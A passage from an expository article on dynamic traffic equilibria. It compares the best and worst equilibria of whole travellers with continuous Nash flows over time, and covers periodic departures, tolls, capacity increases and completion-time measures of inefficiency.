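| 10 | 22 | 11 | 11 | 231 | 21 |

For k = 2, the totals of successive generations in the bad equilibrium are 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 13 and 14, and every later total is 15. In general, the construction reaches the steady state after 2k² + k + 1 generations, or 4 generations for k = 1, 11 for k = 2 and 211 for k = 10. This is faster than in the series-parallel networks of Macko and colleagues, whose Braess ratio also comes close to n − 1. If every edge has capacity 1, those networks need exponentially many edges, whereas the Braess graphs need only 4k + 1.

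Scarsini and colleagues construct this equilibrium in detail but give little argument that no other UFR equilibrium is worse. Checking all the ties confirms this on the four-vertex network. On the larger graphs, a worse equilibrium would raise the price of anarchy above n − 1 and widen the gap, so their main conclusion does not depend on ruling one out.

### Why the slow roads take exactly one step

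The price of stability can be 1 because the slow roads take one time step, the same time a road of capacity 1 needs to let out one person. If the second traveller queues behind the first, she therefore loses exactly as much time as she would on a slow road, which produces the ties.

Suppose instead that the two slow roads of the four-vertex network take T steps each. If T is at least 2, the second traveller of generation 1 strictly prefers to queue for one step, and so do others after her. The rules of the game then give the following values.

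| Transit time of the slow roads | Opt | BEq | WEq | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| T | 2T | 2(2T − 1) | 2(2T + 1) | 2 − 1/T | 2 + 1/T |

The best and the worst equilibrium always differ by 2 steps per traveller, which is a factor of 3 for T = 1 but about 10% for T = 10. As T grows, both ratios approach 2, which is n/2 and also the value in the continuous model. So on this network the large gap between the two measures comes from coarse time steps, but about half of all travel time is still lost when the steps are fine.

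The ratio also depends on how long the rest of the trip is. If all travellers in the original example first cross a common road that takes 9 steps and has room for everyone, each trip takes 10 steps under the planner and 12 in the worst equilibrium. The price of anarchy drops from 3 to 1.2, although each traveller still loses 2 steps.

### Reading a large gap

When the price of anarchy is high and the price of stability is 1, selfish travel can lead to an equilibrium far worse than the optimum or to one that matches it. Which measure is the better guide depends on how travellers choose between equally fast routes.

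Suppose that on the four-vertex network with T = 1, each indifferent traveller picks at random among the equally fast routes that the UFR condition allows. In the efficient pattern, both members of every generation are indifferent between the middle route and an outer one, so sooner or later someone takes the middle route. The total never falls, and from every total below 6 some sequence of ties raises it, so traffic ends in the worst equilibrium with probability 1. If all the equally good routes are equally likely, this takes about ten generations on average. Without coordination, the best equilibrium would soon break down, so the price of anarchy is the realistic forecast here.

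The price of stability is informative if someone can influence how travellers break ties. A navigation service could recommend the outer routes, and no traveller after the first would arrive later by following the advice. But no traveller would arrive later by ignoring it either, so travellers would have to follow it every time. Guiding only the first generations is not enough, because if the first hundred follow the efficient pattern and one person in generation 101 takes the middle road, everyone after her is delayed.

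Directing the early travellers works on networks where no harmful ties remain afterwards. In the example with an access road and two exits, if one person is already waiting at the fast exit, every equilibrium settles at the same total. The four-vertex network has only one state from which the total cannot change, which is the worst state.

A small toll on the middle road is more robust than advice. If travellers value the toll at less than one step, the first traveller still takes the middle road, but everyone after her takes an outer route, which is just as fast and has no toll. The total therefore stays at 2. On parallel roads, a toll has to be as large as the whole wait it replaces, because travellers there have a real reason to prefer the short road.

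Roughgarden studied a stronger form of control in static selfish routing, where a manager routes a small fraction of the traffic centrally so that the remaining, selfish traffic reaches a good equilibrium. The manager may have to send some travellers along routes they would not choose. When the price of stability is 1, no one has to take such a route in the long run.

The remedy thus depends on both ratios. On parallel roads, where both can be high, a planner would have to change what travellers want, for instance with tolls. When the price of anarchy is high and the price of stability is near 1, travellers' interests are compatible with an efficient traffic pattern, but nothing keeps them in it.

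### n − 1 is not a ceiling

Scarsini and colleagues show that for every even n, some network with n vertices has a price of anarchy of n − 1. But n − 1 is not an upper bound for all networks with n vertices, because parallel roads have only two vertices and their price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large. The number of vertices therefore cannot by itself bound the price of anarchy in this game.

Static games have a tight bound of n − 1 for a different measure, the length of the longest trip. Lin and colleagues prove that with one source and one destination, and any continuous delays that never fall with traffic, the longest trip in equilibrium is at most n − 1 times as long as it would be under the routing that minimizes it. For every n, they give a network that reaches this bound. Average latency has no such bound even in static games, as steep delays on Pigou's two roads show.

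Both results assume that everyone travels between the same two points. Lin and colleagues constructed static networks, related to the Fibonacci numbers, with two source–destination pairs, where removing one edge lowers everyone's latency by a factor that grows exponentially with n. Scarsini and colleagues do not consider networks with more than one pair.

They list as an open problem how much worse than the optimum the equilibria of a given network can be. The answer is finite only if queues stay bounded. Besides the theorem for series-parallel networks, there is a 2017 result by Cao and colleagues that travel times stay bounded in their variant with choices at every junction if the network has no cycles and at least as many roads leave each junction as enter it. The Braess graphs have no cycles, but two roads enter each wᵢ and only one leaves, so this result doesn't cover them. We know that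 their queues stop growing in the bad equilibrium only from tracing that equilibrium generation by generation.

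## Periodic departures on parallel roads

In every game so far, the same number of travellers departs at each step, but real traffic has busy and quiet hours. Scarsini and colleagues also studied departures that repeat every K steps, so that generation t + K is as large as generation t. In the pattern (6, 0, 0), for example, six travellers depart at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, and nobody departs in between. For periodic departures on parallel roads, they found exact formulas for the optimal latency and the worst equilibrium latency.

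The formulas assume that departures average γ per step, the capacity of the network. If the average is higher, queues grow without limit, as they do when steady departures exceed capacity. A single generation may be much larger than γ, and then even the planner cannot avoid queues. Because generations differ in size, Opt, BEq and WEq here denote the long-run total latency of the Kγ travellers who depart in each period.

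### Six travellers at every third step

Scarsini and colleagues illustrate the game with two roads of capacity 1 and transit times 1 and 2. If two travellers depart at every step, the total travel time of three generations is 9 steps under the planner and 12 in the worst equilibrium. The same six travellers could instead depart at once, in the pattern (6, 0, 0).

The planner sends three along each road. Those on the short road need 1, 2 and 3 steps and those on the long road 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 15. The last ones leave the short road at step 4 and the long road at step 5. The next group departs at step 4 and reaches the ends of the roads at steps 5 and 6, so it finds no queue. The total is 6 steps more than with steady departures, and all 6 are waiting time.

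Selfish travellers in the first group also have latencies of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The sixth traveller needs 4 steps on either road. If she takes the long road, the next group finds both roads free. If she takes the short road, she leaves it at step 5, when the first member of the next group could otherwise have left it. That traveller then needs 2 steps instead of 1, and the queue never disappears.

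| Traveller in each group | Long-run latency if the sixth always takes the long road | Long-run latency if the sixth ever takes the short road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 18 |

There are no other long-run outcomes, so BEq = Opt = 15 and WEq = 18. The two steps without departures in each period let the queue shrink but do not remove the extra latency, because the traffic in the next peak needs every exit that the roads offer in the meantime, and one is already taken.

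### Counting how uneven the departures are

Scarsini and colleagues measure how far a pattern is from steady departures by counting moves. A move takes one traveller from a step with more than γ departures and lets her depart one step later. Because the pattern repeats, a traveller moved from the last step of a period departs at the first step. D is the smallest number of moves needed to reach γ departures at every step.

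For (6, 0, 0) with γ = 2, the moves are

(6, 0, 0) → (5, 1, 0) → (4, 2, 0) → (3, 3, 0) → (2, 4, 0) → (2, 3, 1) → (2, 2, 2),

so D = 6. The order of the departures matters as well as their sizes. In slides on the same work, Scarsini and colleagues compare (3, 1, 2), which needs one move, with (3, 2, 1), which needs two. In the first pattern a quiet step follows the peak immediately and absorbs the extra traveller. In the second she has to be passed on twice.

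If a gate in front of the roads let γ people through per step, D would be the total waiting time there per period, because each move corresponds to one person waiting one step at the gate. With (6, 0, 0), four people wait during the first step and two during the second, so D = 6.

Suppose one traveller too many departs at each of L steps, and one too few at each of the next L steps. The queue at the gate grows to L people and shrinks back to zero, so D = L². A peak that lasts twice as long causes four times as much waiting, although the excess at each step is the same.

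### The same increase for planner and equilibrium

Scarsini and colleagues proved that on parallel roads, for any pattern with an average of γ departures per step,

Opt(pattern) = K · Opt(steady) + D,

WEq(pattern) = K · WEq(steady) + D,

where the steady values are those for a single generation of γ travellers. For (6, 0, 0) this gives 9 + 6 = 15 and 12 + 6 = 18. For (3, 1, 2) on the same roads, it gives 10 and 13.

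The proof shows that each move reduces total travel time by exactly one step per period. If more than γ people depart together, some of them must wait. Suppose the last person in the generation who meets a queue instead departs one step later, at the head of the next generation. If she takes the same road, she leaves it at the same time as before, so her trip is one step shorter. No one else's travel time changes, because those behind her are still behind her. After D moves, departures are steady and total travel time per period is D steps lower.

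This argument is nearly complete for the planner. For the worst equilibrium, Scarsini and colleagues also have to check that the delayed traveller has no better road and that the step can be reversed. Reversing it is harder because a traveller who departs earlier may take a place that someone else would have chosen. In some cases, each traveller after her then takes the road of the person before them, until this reaches someone who did not have to wait.

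Scarsini and colleagues give no formula for the best equilibrium, but counting exits shows that it rises by D too:

BEq(pattern) = K · BEq(steady) + D.

To see why, consider a step t at which nobody would be waiting at the imaginary gate, such as the third step of (6, 0, 0). In the long run, travellers use every exit of the longest road, whose transit time is τ*. Whoever takes that road's exit at step t + τ* departed at step t or earlier and would have preferred any earlier exit on a shorter road, so all those earlier exits must be taken by step t. The network must then hold at least γτ* − Γ′ people, where Γ′ is the combined capacity of the shorter roads. This number is BEq for steady departures. If indifferent travellers always take the longest road, the network holds exactly that many. At every other step it also holds the people who would be waiting at the gate, which adds D over a period.

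The best and worst equilibria therefore differ by Γ′ steps per generation on average, however uneven the departures are. On the two roads above, the difference is 1 step per generation, or 3 steps per period.

### Longer trips and a lower price of anarchy

With steady departures on these two roads, the price of anarchy is 12/9 = 4/3. With the pattern (6, 0, 0) it is 18/15 = 6/5, so the uneven pattern is more efficient by this measure. However, the average trip in the worst equilibrium takes 3 steps instead of 2, and only the first two members of each group travel as fast as they would with steady departures.

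The ratio falls because D adds equally to the numerator and the denominator, leaving their difference at 3 steps per period. The ratio falls further as the period gets longer. The next table shows this for the same two roads when all 2K travellers of a period depart at its first step, so that D is K(K − 1).

| Period K | Average latency under the planner | Average latency in the worst equilibrium | Price of anarchy |
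|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 6 | 6.5 | 1.08 |
| 60 | 31 | 31.5 | 1.02 |

In each row, selfish routing adds half a step to the average traveller's latency. The price of anarchy approaches 1 only because travellers spend more and more time in unavoidable queues even under the planner's routing.

Travellers can also face long delays when the price of anarchy is low. On the roads with transit times 1 and 10 and capacities 100 and 1, the price of anarchy is 9.2 under steady departures. If 1,010 travellers instead depart together every ten steps, the price of anarchy is 2.6, but the average traveller still takes 8.9 steps longer than on the planner's routes.

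The price of anarchy thus compares two ways of routing the same departures, so it is a poor guide to which departure pattern is better. In the example with (6, 0, 0), perfect route guidance would lower the worst total from 18 to 15. Spreading the departures evenly would lower it to 12, even if travellers kept choosing the worst equilibrium. They would arrive at the same times as before but wait before departure instead of on the road, and the model counts only time on the road. Whether this is a real gain depends on how much people mind waiting at home.

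### Spare capacity and other networks

The formulas apply only when the average inflow equals the network's capacity. An example in the slides has four roads of capacity 1, with transit times 1, 2, 3 and 3, but an average of only three departures per step. If three travellers depart at every step, the worst equilibrium has a total latency of 9 per generation, or 18 for two generations. If six depart at every second step, the total for those six is only 16, although turning (6, 0) into (3, 3) takes three moves.

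In this example, people use the spare road when departures are uneven. Under steady departures, the queues on the shorter roads never shrink, and one of the two 3-step roads is enough for everyone who does not fit on them. A group of six needs both 3-step roads, and the queues on the shorter roads shrink in the step without departures. The first two members of each group then need 2 steps, and the other four need 3. The planner's total rises from 12 to 14 because six people who depart together cannot all avoid waiting. The price of anarchy therefore falls from 1.5 to 1.14, this time partly because the worst equilibrium has improved.

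For networks with junctions, Scarsini and colleagues only conjecture, based on many examples they solved numerically, that uneven departures never raise the equilibrium cost by more than D. If they are right, a bound on the worst equilibrium for steady departures also gives a bound for every periodic pattern.

The conjectured limit can be reached on the four-vertex Braess network with slow roads of 1 step. Under steady departures, two generations have a total latency of 12 in the worst equilibrium. If groups of four depart every second step, D is 2 and the conjectured limit is 14. A hand calculation gives an equilibrium in which each group's total latency is 14 from the fourth group onwards, with individual latencies of 3, 3, 4 and 4. This does not rule out a worse equilibrium, but it shows that no bound below D on the increase would hold for all networks.

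Nobody appears to have published a proof or a counterexample since. The closest result is the theorem of Cao and colleagues that travel times stay bounded on series-parallel networks if no generation is larger than the network's capacity. When the average generation size equals the capacity, this condition allows only steady departures, so the theorem covers none of the patterns in the conjecture. Research on the continuous model also concentrates on steady traffic. For example, *Long-term Behavior of Nash Flows over Time with Tolls* (2026) adds a price to each road but still analyses the long run under a constant inflow.

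## Continuous traffic, where best and worst coincide

In the continuous model, all equilibria of a network have the same travel times, so the price of anarchy equals the price of stability. This is because each traveller is infinitely small and delays nobody noticeably. With whole travellers, the way one person breaks a tie can delay everyone behind her by a full time step.

### Traffic as a fluid

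In 2011, Roland Koch and Martin Skutella analysed Vickrey's queues in networks and introduced the equilibrium now called a Nash flow over time.

Traffic enters the source at a constant rate d, starting at time 0. Each edge e has a transit time τₑ and a capacity γₑ, which is now the highest rate at which traffic can leave it. Neither has to be a whole number. If traffic enters the edge at a rate f above γₑ, a queue grows at rate f − γₑ. A traveller who joins a queue of volume z waits for time z/γₑ. In a Nash flow over time, every traveller takes a route that gets her to the destination as early as possible, given the queues she will meet when she reaches each edge.

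Traffic enters at rate 2 and can take either of the two roads, which have transit times 1 and 3 and capacity 1 each. At first everyone chooses the short road. Its queue grows by 1 per unit of time, so a traveller who departs at time θ waits θ and needs 1 + θ in total. At time 2, a trip on the short road takes 3, the same as on the other road. From then on, half of the traffic takes each road, the queue stays at 2, and every trip takes 3.

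The total latency of the travellers who depart in one unit of time is therefore 2 · 3 = 6. The planner's total is still 4, because the averaging argument for whole travellers also works for a fluid. The ratio is 3/2, the same as in the worst equilibrium of whole travellers.

### Why the travel times are unique

From time 2 onwards every traveller is indifferent between the two roads, but the traffic can only split evenly. If more than half chose the short road for any length of time, the wait there would rise above 2 and the next travellers would strictly prefer the long road, while if less than half did, the wait would fall below 2 and the next travellers would all prefer the short road. In the best equilibrium with whole travellers, the wait on the short road stays one step below this level, which is possible only because the first traveller of each generation uses up the advantage of a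 whole step.

The general argument uses the fact that in equilibrium nobody overtakes anyone who departed earlier. A traveller's trip therefore depends only on those ahead of her, so one can construct the equilibrium forwards in time. Let ℓᵥ(θ) be the earliest time at which someone who departs at time θ can reach vertex v, with rate of change ℓᵥ′. Let xₑ be the rate at which travellers departing at θ choose edge e, which leads from v to w. If e has a queue, the earliest arrival time at w through e increases at the rate xₑ/γₑ. Without a queue, it increases at the larger of ℓᵥ′ and xₑ/γₑ. In equilibrium, ℓ_w′ is the smallest of these rates over all edges into w that lie on quickest routes, and every edge in use has this rate.

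Koch and Skutella called a solution of these conditions a thin flow. On the two roads, x = 2 on the short road in the first phase, so each unit of later departure delays arrival by 2 units and lengthens the trip by 1. In the second phase, x = 1 on each road, so each unit of later departure delays arrival by 1 unit and the trip length stays the same.

Cominetti, Correa and Larré (2014), in *Dynamic Equilibria in Fluid Queueing Networks*, proved that the conditions always have a solution and that the rates ℓᵥ′ are the same in every solution. The flows xₑ can differ. For example, if two identical roads each have room for all the traffic, it can split between them in any way and all trips still take equally long. Following the solutions from phase to phase produces an equilibrium, and Cominetti and colleagues showed that its travel times are unique within a natural family of flows.

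The remaining possibility was that an equilibrium might pass through infinitely many ever shorter phases immediately after some moment, spiralling away from a state that the construction leaves in a straight line. Olver, Sering and Vargas Koch (2021), in *Continuity, Uniqueness and Long-Term Behavior of Nash Flows Over Time*, ruled this out by zooming in on such a state. At that scale, a path leading away from the state is still valid when shrunk by any factor. They proved that every path in the magnified picture settles into the same direction after a finite time. Because of the scaling, a path that starts very close to the state must settle very quickly. A spiral that started at the state itself would still be very close to it soon after the start, so it would have to settle at once, which leaves only the straight path.

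Everyone who departs at time θ therefore has the same travel time in every equilibrium, so WEq and BEq are equal and there is only one ratio to compute.

### Two linear programs and the volume in the queues

Cominetti, Correa and Olver proved in *Long term behavior of dynamic equilibria in fluid queuing networks* that if d is at most the capacity of the minimum cut, all queues stop changing after a finite time. They describe the resulting steady state with two linear programs, which are problems of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The first is the planner's minimum-cost flow:

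minimise Σₑ τₑyₑ over all flows y of value d with 0 ≤ yₑ ≤ γₑ.

The second, its dual, has a variable Dᵥ for each vertex and a variable qₑ for each edge:

maximise d · D_t − Σₑ γₑqₑ,

subject to D_s = 0, qₑ ≥ 0, and D_w ≤ Dᵥ + τₑ + qₑ for every edge e from v to w.

In a steady state, Dᵥ is the shortest travel time from the source to v and qₑ is the wait on edge e. These values satisfy the constraints, because nobody needs longer to reach w than she would through v. Two further facts hold. An edge in use lies on a quickest route, so its constraint holds with equality. An edge with a queue carries traffic exactly at its capacity, or the queue would grow or shrink. By the theory of linear programming, these two facts make both solutions optimal. The steady traffic is therefore a minimum-cost flow, on any network, and the two optimal values are equal:

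Σₑ τₑyₑ = d · D_t − Σₑ γₑqₑ.

The left side is Opt. On the right, d · D_t is the total latency in equilibrium per unit of time, and γₑqₑ is the volume of the queue on edge e. Hence

equilibrium latency − Opt = total volume waiting in queues.

On the two roads this is 6 − 4 = 2. The worst equilibrium on parallel roads has the same property, and for a fluid it holds on every network with d ≤ γ. Selfish traffic produces flows that a planner could have chosen, and all the excess latency comes from waiting. Since Opt equals the volume of traffic in motion, the price of anarchy is 1 plus the ratio of waiting to moving traffic.

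### Why the queues stop changing

The proof follows the value of the dual objective as the equilibrium develops. For travellers who depart at time θ, let

Φ(θ) = d · (ℓ_t(θ) − θ) − Σₑ zₑ,

where zₑ is the volume of the queue that such a traveller meets on edge e if she gets there as early as possible. The travel times and waits at any moment satisfy the constraints of the dual, so Φ never exceeds Opt. Cominetti, Correa and Olver showed that Φ rises until the queues have settled. Only finitely many combinations of quickest routes and queues exist, so its speed cannot become arbitrarily small and Φ must stop rising after a finite time. On the two roads, Φ(θ) = 2(1 + θ) − θ = 2 + θ, which climbs from 2 to Opt = 4 exactly when the queue stops growing.

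Simpler quantities, such as the total delay or the time spent queueing, do not always rise. In the series-parallel example with about 8% spare capacity, trips get shorter in the last phase before the steady state. If the inflow is 1 and the slow roads take time 1, Φ still rises from about 0.658 to 0.667 during that phase, because the queues shrink by more than the travel time.

If the inflow and all capacities are whole numbers, the steady state arrives by time 2M²S, where M is the sum of all capacities and S the sum of all transit times. For the two roads this bound is 32, but the steady state arrives at time 2. Some networks take much longer. Suppose traffic enters at rate 1, a road with transit time 0 has capacity 1 − 2⁻²⁰, and a road with transit time 1 has capacity 1. The wait on the first road takes more than a million units of time to reach 1, and nobody uses the second road until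 then.

If the inflow d exceeds the network's capacity γ, the queues cannot all reach constant lengths. Olver and colleagues proved a conjecture by Cominetti, Correa and Olver that the equilibrium still reaches a final phase, in which every queue changes at a constant rate. Trips then lengthen by d/γ − 1 per unit of time, the slowest rate the capacity allows.

### When history decides

When the dual has several optimal solutions, the linear programs do not determine the queues. The simplest case is a single road with capacity 1 and inflow 1, where a queue of any length at time 0 keeps that length forever.

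The same happens on every network when d = γ, the case for which Scarsini and colleagues defined their ratios. Adding a wait of 1 to every edge of a minimum cut raises D_t by 1 and the volume in the queues by γ. The dual objective changes by d − γ = 0, so the new solution is also optimal. An equilibrium that starts from an empty network still has unique travel times, but one has to follow it from the beginning to find which solution it reaches.

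The network with an access road, two exits and a direct road is an example. Its transit times and capacities are the same as before, and traffic enters at rate 3. The thin-flow conditions give three phases:

| Departure time | Roads in use | Trip at the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | Access road, fast exit | 1 |
| 1/2 to 5/6 | The same and the direct road | 7/6 |
| From 5/6 | All four | 7/6 |

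In the first phase, queues form on both the access road and the fast exit. When the wait at the fast exit reaches 1 and the slow exit becomes attractive, the access road still has a wait of 1/6. The inflow of three units of traffic per unit of time then uses the network's whole capacity, so this wait never disappears. The direct road also has a wait of 1/6. The equilibrium latency is 3 · 7/6 = 3.5, compared with an optimum of 2. The difference of 1.5 is the total volume in the queues: 1/3 on the access road, 1 at the fast exit and 1/6 on the direct road.

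The dual also has an optimal solution without the two waits of 1/6, in which every trip takes 1 and the latency is 3. Traffic would settle into this solution immediately if a queue of volume 1 were already at the fast exit at time 0. The initial-queue paradox of Scarsini and colleagues is less ambiguous in the continuous model, because the network has only one equilibrium latency and the initial queue lowers it from 3.5 to 3.

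A little spare capacity has the same long-run effect. If all four capacities are 1% larger, the dual solution is unique and every trip eventually takes 1 unit of time. The extra waits first grow to almost 1/6 and then take about 16 units of time to disappear. With a 0.1% increase, they take about ten times as long.

This is consistent with another theorem of Olver and colleagues, by which small changes in a network change its equilibrium only slightly. For changes in capacity, the theorem covers travel times only up to a fixed date, however late. Over an unlimited period, travel times in two almost identical networks can drift apart, and a long-run average depends only on the eventual travel times. The price of anarchy can therefore jump at d = γ even though traffic over the first hour or day barely changes.

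### From whole travellers to a fluid

To compare the two models, keep all rates fixed and shorten the time step. Let a step last h units of time and let each traveller count as a volume of h, so that the inflow and the capacities per unit of time are the same as before. On the two roads, the transit times are then 1/h and 3/h steps. The formula for the best equilibrium on parallel roads gives 6/h − 1 steps per generation, which is 6 − h units of time. There are 1/h generations per unit of time and each traveller has volume h, so the best equilibrium latency per unit of time is

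BEq = 6 − h.

The worst equilibrium latency is 6 for every h. The best is 5 when h = 1, 5.5 when h = 1/2, and 5.9 when h = 1/10. As h shrinks, the price of stability rises from 1.25 towards 1.5, the ratio in the continuous model.

On parallel roads the fluid thus behaves like the worst equilibrium of whole travellers. On the Braess graphs it lies halfway between the extremes. In the k-th graph, with n = 2k + 2 vertices and an inflow of k + 1, traffic starts on the k shortcuts. The thin-flow conditions give k + 1 phases, each of which lasts k units of time, lengthens the trip by 1 and ends when another slow route becomes competitive. At time k(k + 1) the queues stop growing. The wait is then k + 1 − i on s→vᵢ and i on wᵢ→t, half as long as in the bad equilibrium of whole travellers. Every trip takes k + 1 instead of 1, so the ratio is

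k + 1 = n/2.

This is halfway between 1, the price of stability with whole travellers and steps of length 1, and n − 1, the price of anarchy. The volume in the queues is k(k + 1), which equals (k + 1)² − (k + 1), as the linear programs require. Closing the shortcuts in advance would lower the latency by the same factor of n/2, which is the limit for closing k edges in the static model.

| Network | Opt | BEq, whole travellers | Continuous equilibrium | WEq, whole travellers |
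|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads with times 1 and 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Access road, two exits, direct road | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Braess graph, 4 vertices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Braess graph, 8 vertices | 4 | 4 | 16 | 28 |

On the four-vertex Braess graph, a slow road that takes T steps corresponds to a time step of h = 1/T, so the two ratios found earlier are 2 − h and 2 + h.

In *Convergence of Approximate and Packet Routing Equilibria to Nash Flows Over Time*, Olver, Sering and Vargas Koch (2024) proved that such gaps close in general. They consider traffic patterns in which each traveller leaves every vertex on her route at most δ after the earliest time she could have reached it. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, in all these patterns, the earliest arrival times stay within ε of those in the Nash flow over time. If each packet, or whole traveller, is treated as a block of fluid that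 moves together, an equilibrium of packets of size β is such a pattern, with δ at most proportional to β.

The same bound holds for every departure time, however late. If every trip differs from its continuous counterpart by at most ε + δ, so does the average over any number of trips. As the packets shrink, their best and worst long-run latencies therefore converge to the same value. A separate bound for each fixed departure time would not have been enough, as the example with 1% more capacity shows.

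The main difficulty in the proof is that the disturbances never end. Each packet arrives slightly earlier or later than the fluid, and these small errors could add up over an infinite period. Olver and colleagues had to show that when a queue is slightly longer than in the Nash flow over time, later errors do not keep increasing the difference.

The same theorem applies to travellers who accept any route within a small ε of the quickest, as many real drivers probably do. It also implies that queues stay bounded if packets are small enough, on every network whose capacity is at least the inflow and not only on series-parallel ones. The required packet size depends on the network, and the proof gives no practical estimate of it.

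The packet model differs slightly from the game of Scarsini and colleagues. In the packet model, a packet enters an edge only after the previous edge has processed all of it, and every edge must have a positive transit time. But the Braess graphs have edges with transit time 0. Olver and colleagues expect that the result extends to networks like these, where no cycle consists only of edges with transit time 0, and that their method also works for other packet models. The figures for the two roads and the four-vertex graph agree with this.

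### Which capacity increases help

Dahlmeier and colleagues also worked out where the capacity thresholds for the long-run travel time can occur. At any threshold, the vertices can be split into two groups, one with the source and one with the destination, so that the total capacity of some edges from the first group to the second, minus that of some edges from the second to the first, equals d.

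Crossing a threshold can make trips longer if the network is not series-parallel. In one of their examples, a Braess network, raising the middle road's capacity from 0.1 to 0.3 lengthens the long-run trip from 3 to 4, but raising it to 1.1 shortens the trip to 2.

Dahlmeier and colleagues asked how best to distribute a budget of extra capacity over the edges. This problem is NP-hard even on a chain of two-road links, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves all cases unless P = NP. Suppose each link has a slow road with room for everybody and a faster road that is slightly too narrow. Widening the fast road by the missing amount shortens every trip by a fixed time, but widening it by less achieves nothing in the long run. The planner must therefore choose which fast roads to widen fully. This is the knapsack problem of choosing items for a bag of limited size, with the missing capacities as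 weights and the time savings as values.

For example, suppose the budget is 5 units of capacity and four links lack 2, 3, 4 and 5 units. Completing them would save 3, 4, 5 and 6 minutes respectively. The best plan completes the first two links and saves 7 minutes. Spending the whole budget on the fourth link, which has the largest saving, saves only 6 minutes.

On series-parallel networks with whole-number inflow and capacities, an algorithm finds the best plan in time proportional to the number of edges times (dB)², where B is the budget. A faster algorithm reaches the same travel time if it may exceed the budget slightly. The problem is much harder on general networks, where no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the best travel time for budget B unless P = NP, even if it may spend almost n times that budget, where n is the number of vertices.

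### Tolls

Tolls on the short road or the middle road removed the waste in the earlier examples, but in general, fixed tolls make equilibria less predictable. Each traveller now minimises her travel time plus tolls. Someone who pays for a fast road can overtake a person who left earlier on a free one, so a trip no longer depends only on the people who set out before it.

*Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* (Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch, 2025) shows that equilibrium costs need not be unique when roads have tolls. In its example, two roads lead to a junction, one with a toll of 2 and no travel time, the other free with a travel time of 1. Traffic enters at rate 2, and a road of capacity 1 leads on from the junction. If everyone takes the toll road, a traveller who departs at time θ meets a queue of length θ and has a total cost of 2 + θ. Switching to the free road would not help her, because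 she would reach the junction one unit later, find a queue of length θ + 1 and have the same total cost. If everyone takes the free road, the queue starts one unit later and the cost is 1 + θ. Nobody gains by switching in this case either. A traveller's cost therefore differs by 1 between the two equilibria, even though the traffic is infinitely divisible.

The inflow in this example is twice the capacity of the last road, so the queue grows forever. Rosner and colleagues also found a network, with the same inflow and the same capacity at the end, where traffic never reaches a steady state. The wait on its toll road is 1/3 after the first phase, then 4/9, then 13/27, and it approaches 1/2 but never reaches it.

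For an inflow strictly below the network's capacity, Graf, Ritter and Vargas Koch proved in *Long-term Behavior of Nash Flows over Time with Tolls* that all queues stay bounded. The two linear programs still describe the steady states if one adds each edge's toll to its transit time. The queues get arbitrarily close to the optimal solutions of the dual but may not reach them in finite time. In one of their examples, an ever smaller part of a queue keeps moving from one road to another. If the dual solution is unique, the queues converge to it, so not reaching it in finite time doesn't change the long-run average.

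Since the steady traffic now minimises time plus tolls, a badly chosen toll can move it away from the planner's routes. Suppose the long road has room for all the traffic. A toll of 2.5 on the short road would eventually send everyone along the long road, because time plus toll would be 3.5 even on an empty short road, compared with 3 on the long road. The total latency would then be 6, the same as without a toll. A toll just below 2 would keep the short road full with almost no queue, and the total latency would be close to 4.

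If the dual has several solutions, it is an open question whether the queues can drift among them forever. The proof that queues stay bounded assumes some spare capacity, so it does not cover an inflow equal to the network's capacity.

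## Measuring by completion time

Long-run latency describes traffic that flows indefinitely. In an evacuation or a large file transfer, the traffic is finite, and what usually matters is when the last person or packet arrives. To model these cases, researchers fix an amount of traffic M that enters the network at a constant rate d. Travellers choose their routes as before. The completion time, or makespan, is the time from the first departure to the last arrival. Another price of anarchy is the completion time in equilibrium divided by the shortest one a planner can achieve.

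### The last arrival on two roads

Continuous traffic enters at rate 2 and can use two roads with transit times 1 and 3 and capacity 1 each. A planner who wants to finish by time T can have the short road deliver traffic from time 1 to T and the long road from time 3 to T. Together they deliver (T − 1) + (T − 3) units, so for M units the planner needs

T_OPT = M/2 + 2.

(Amounts below 2 units go on the short road alone.) In equilibrium nobody takes the long road before time 2, so nobody arrives by it before time 5. From then on every trip takes 3. If M is at least 4, the last traveller departs at time M/2 and arrives at

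T_EQ = M/2 + 3.

The equilibrium finishes one unit of time later than the planner's solution, however much traffic there is. Between times 3 and 5, the long road delivers 2 units of traffic under the planner and none in equilibrium. The two roads together need one extra unit of time to deliver those 2 units, and the equilibrium falls no further behind.

| Amount of traffic | Planner | Equilibrium | Ratio |
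|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 52 | 53 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 502 | 503 | 1.002 |

The long-run latency ratio on these roads is 3/2, which counts the wait of 2 for every traveller on the short road. Completion time is affected only by the delay of the last arrival, because the road keeps delivering other people while each traveller queues. The completion-time ratio compares that delay with the whole duration instead of a single trip.

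The ratio also tends to 1 as M grows on every network whose capacity is at least d. Trips in equilibrium settle at some length Δ, so when M is large the last traveller arrives at time M/d + Δ. No planner can finish before M/d, when the last traveller departs. *On the Price of Anarchy for Flows over Time* (Correa, Cristi and Oosterwijk, 2021) derives this limit from the theorem that queues stop changing after a finite time.

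Networks with a very high latency ratio can have a completion-time ratio close to 1 for any amount of traffic. The next table gives both ratios for continuous traffic with an inflow equal to the network's capacity. The completion-time ratio shown is the largest over all M, calculated by hand from the equilibria described earlier.

| Network | Long-run latency ratio | Largest completion-time ratio |
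|---|---|---|
| Roads with times 1 and 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Roads with times 1 and 10, capacities 100 and 1 | 9.2 | 1.01 |
| Braess graph, 4 vertices | 2 | 1.33 |
| Braess graph, 8 vertices | 4 | 1.23 |
| Braess graph, 22 vertices | 11 | 1.09 |

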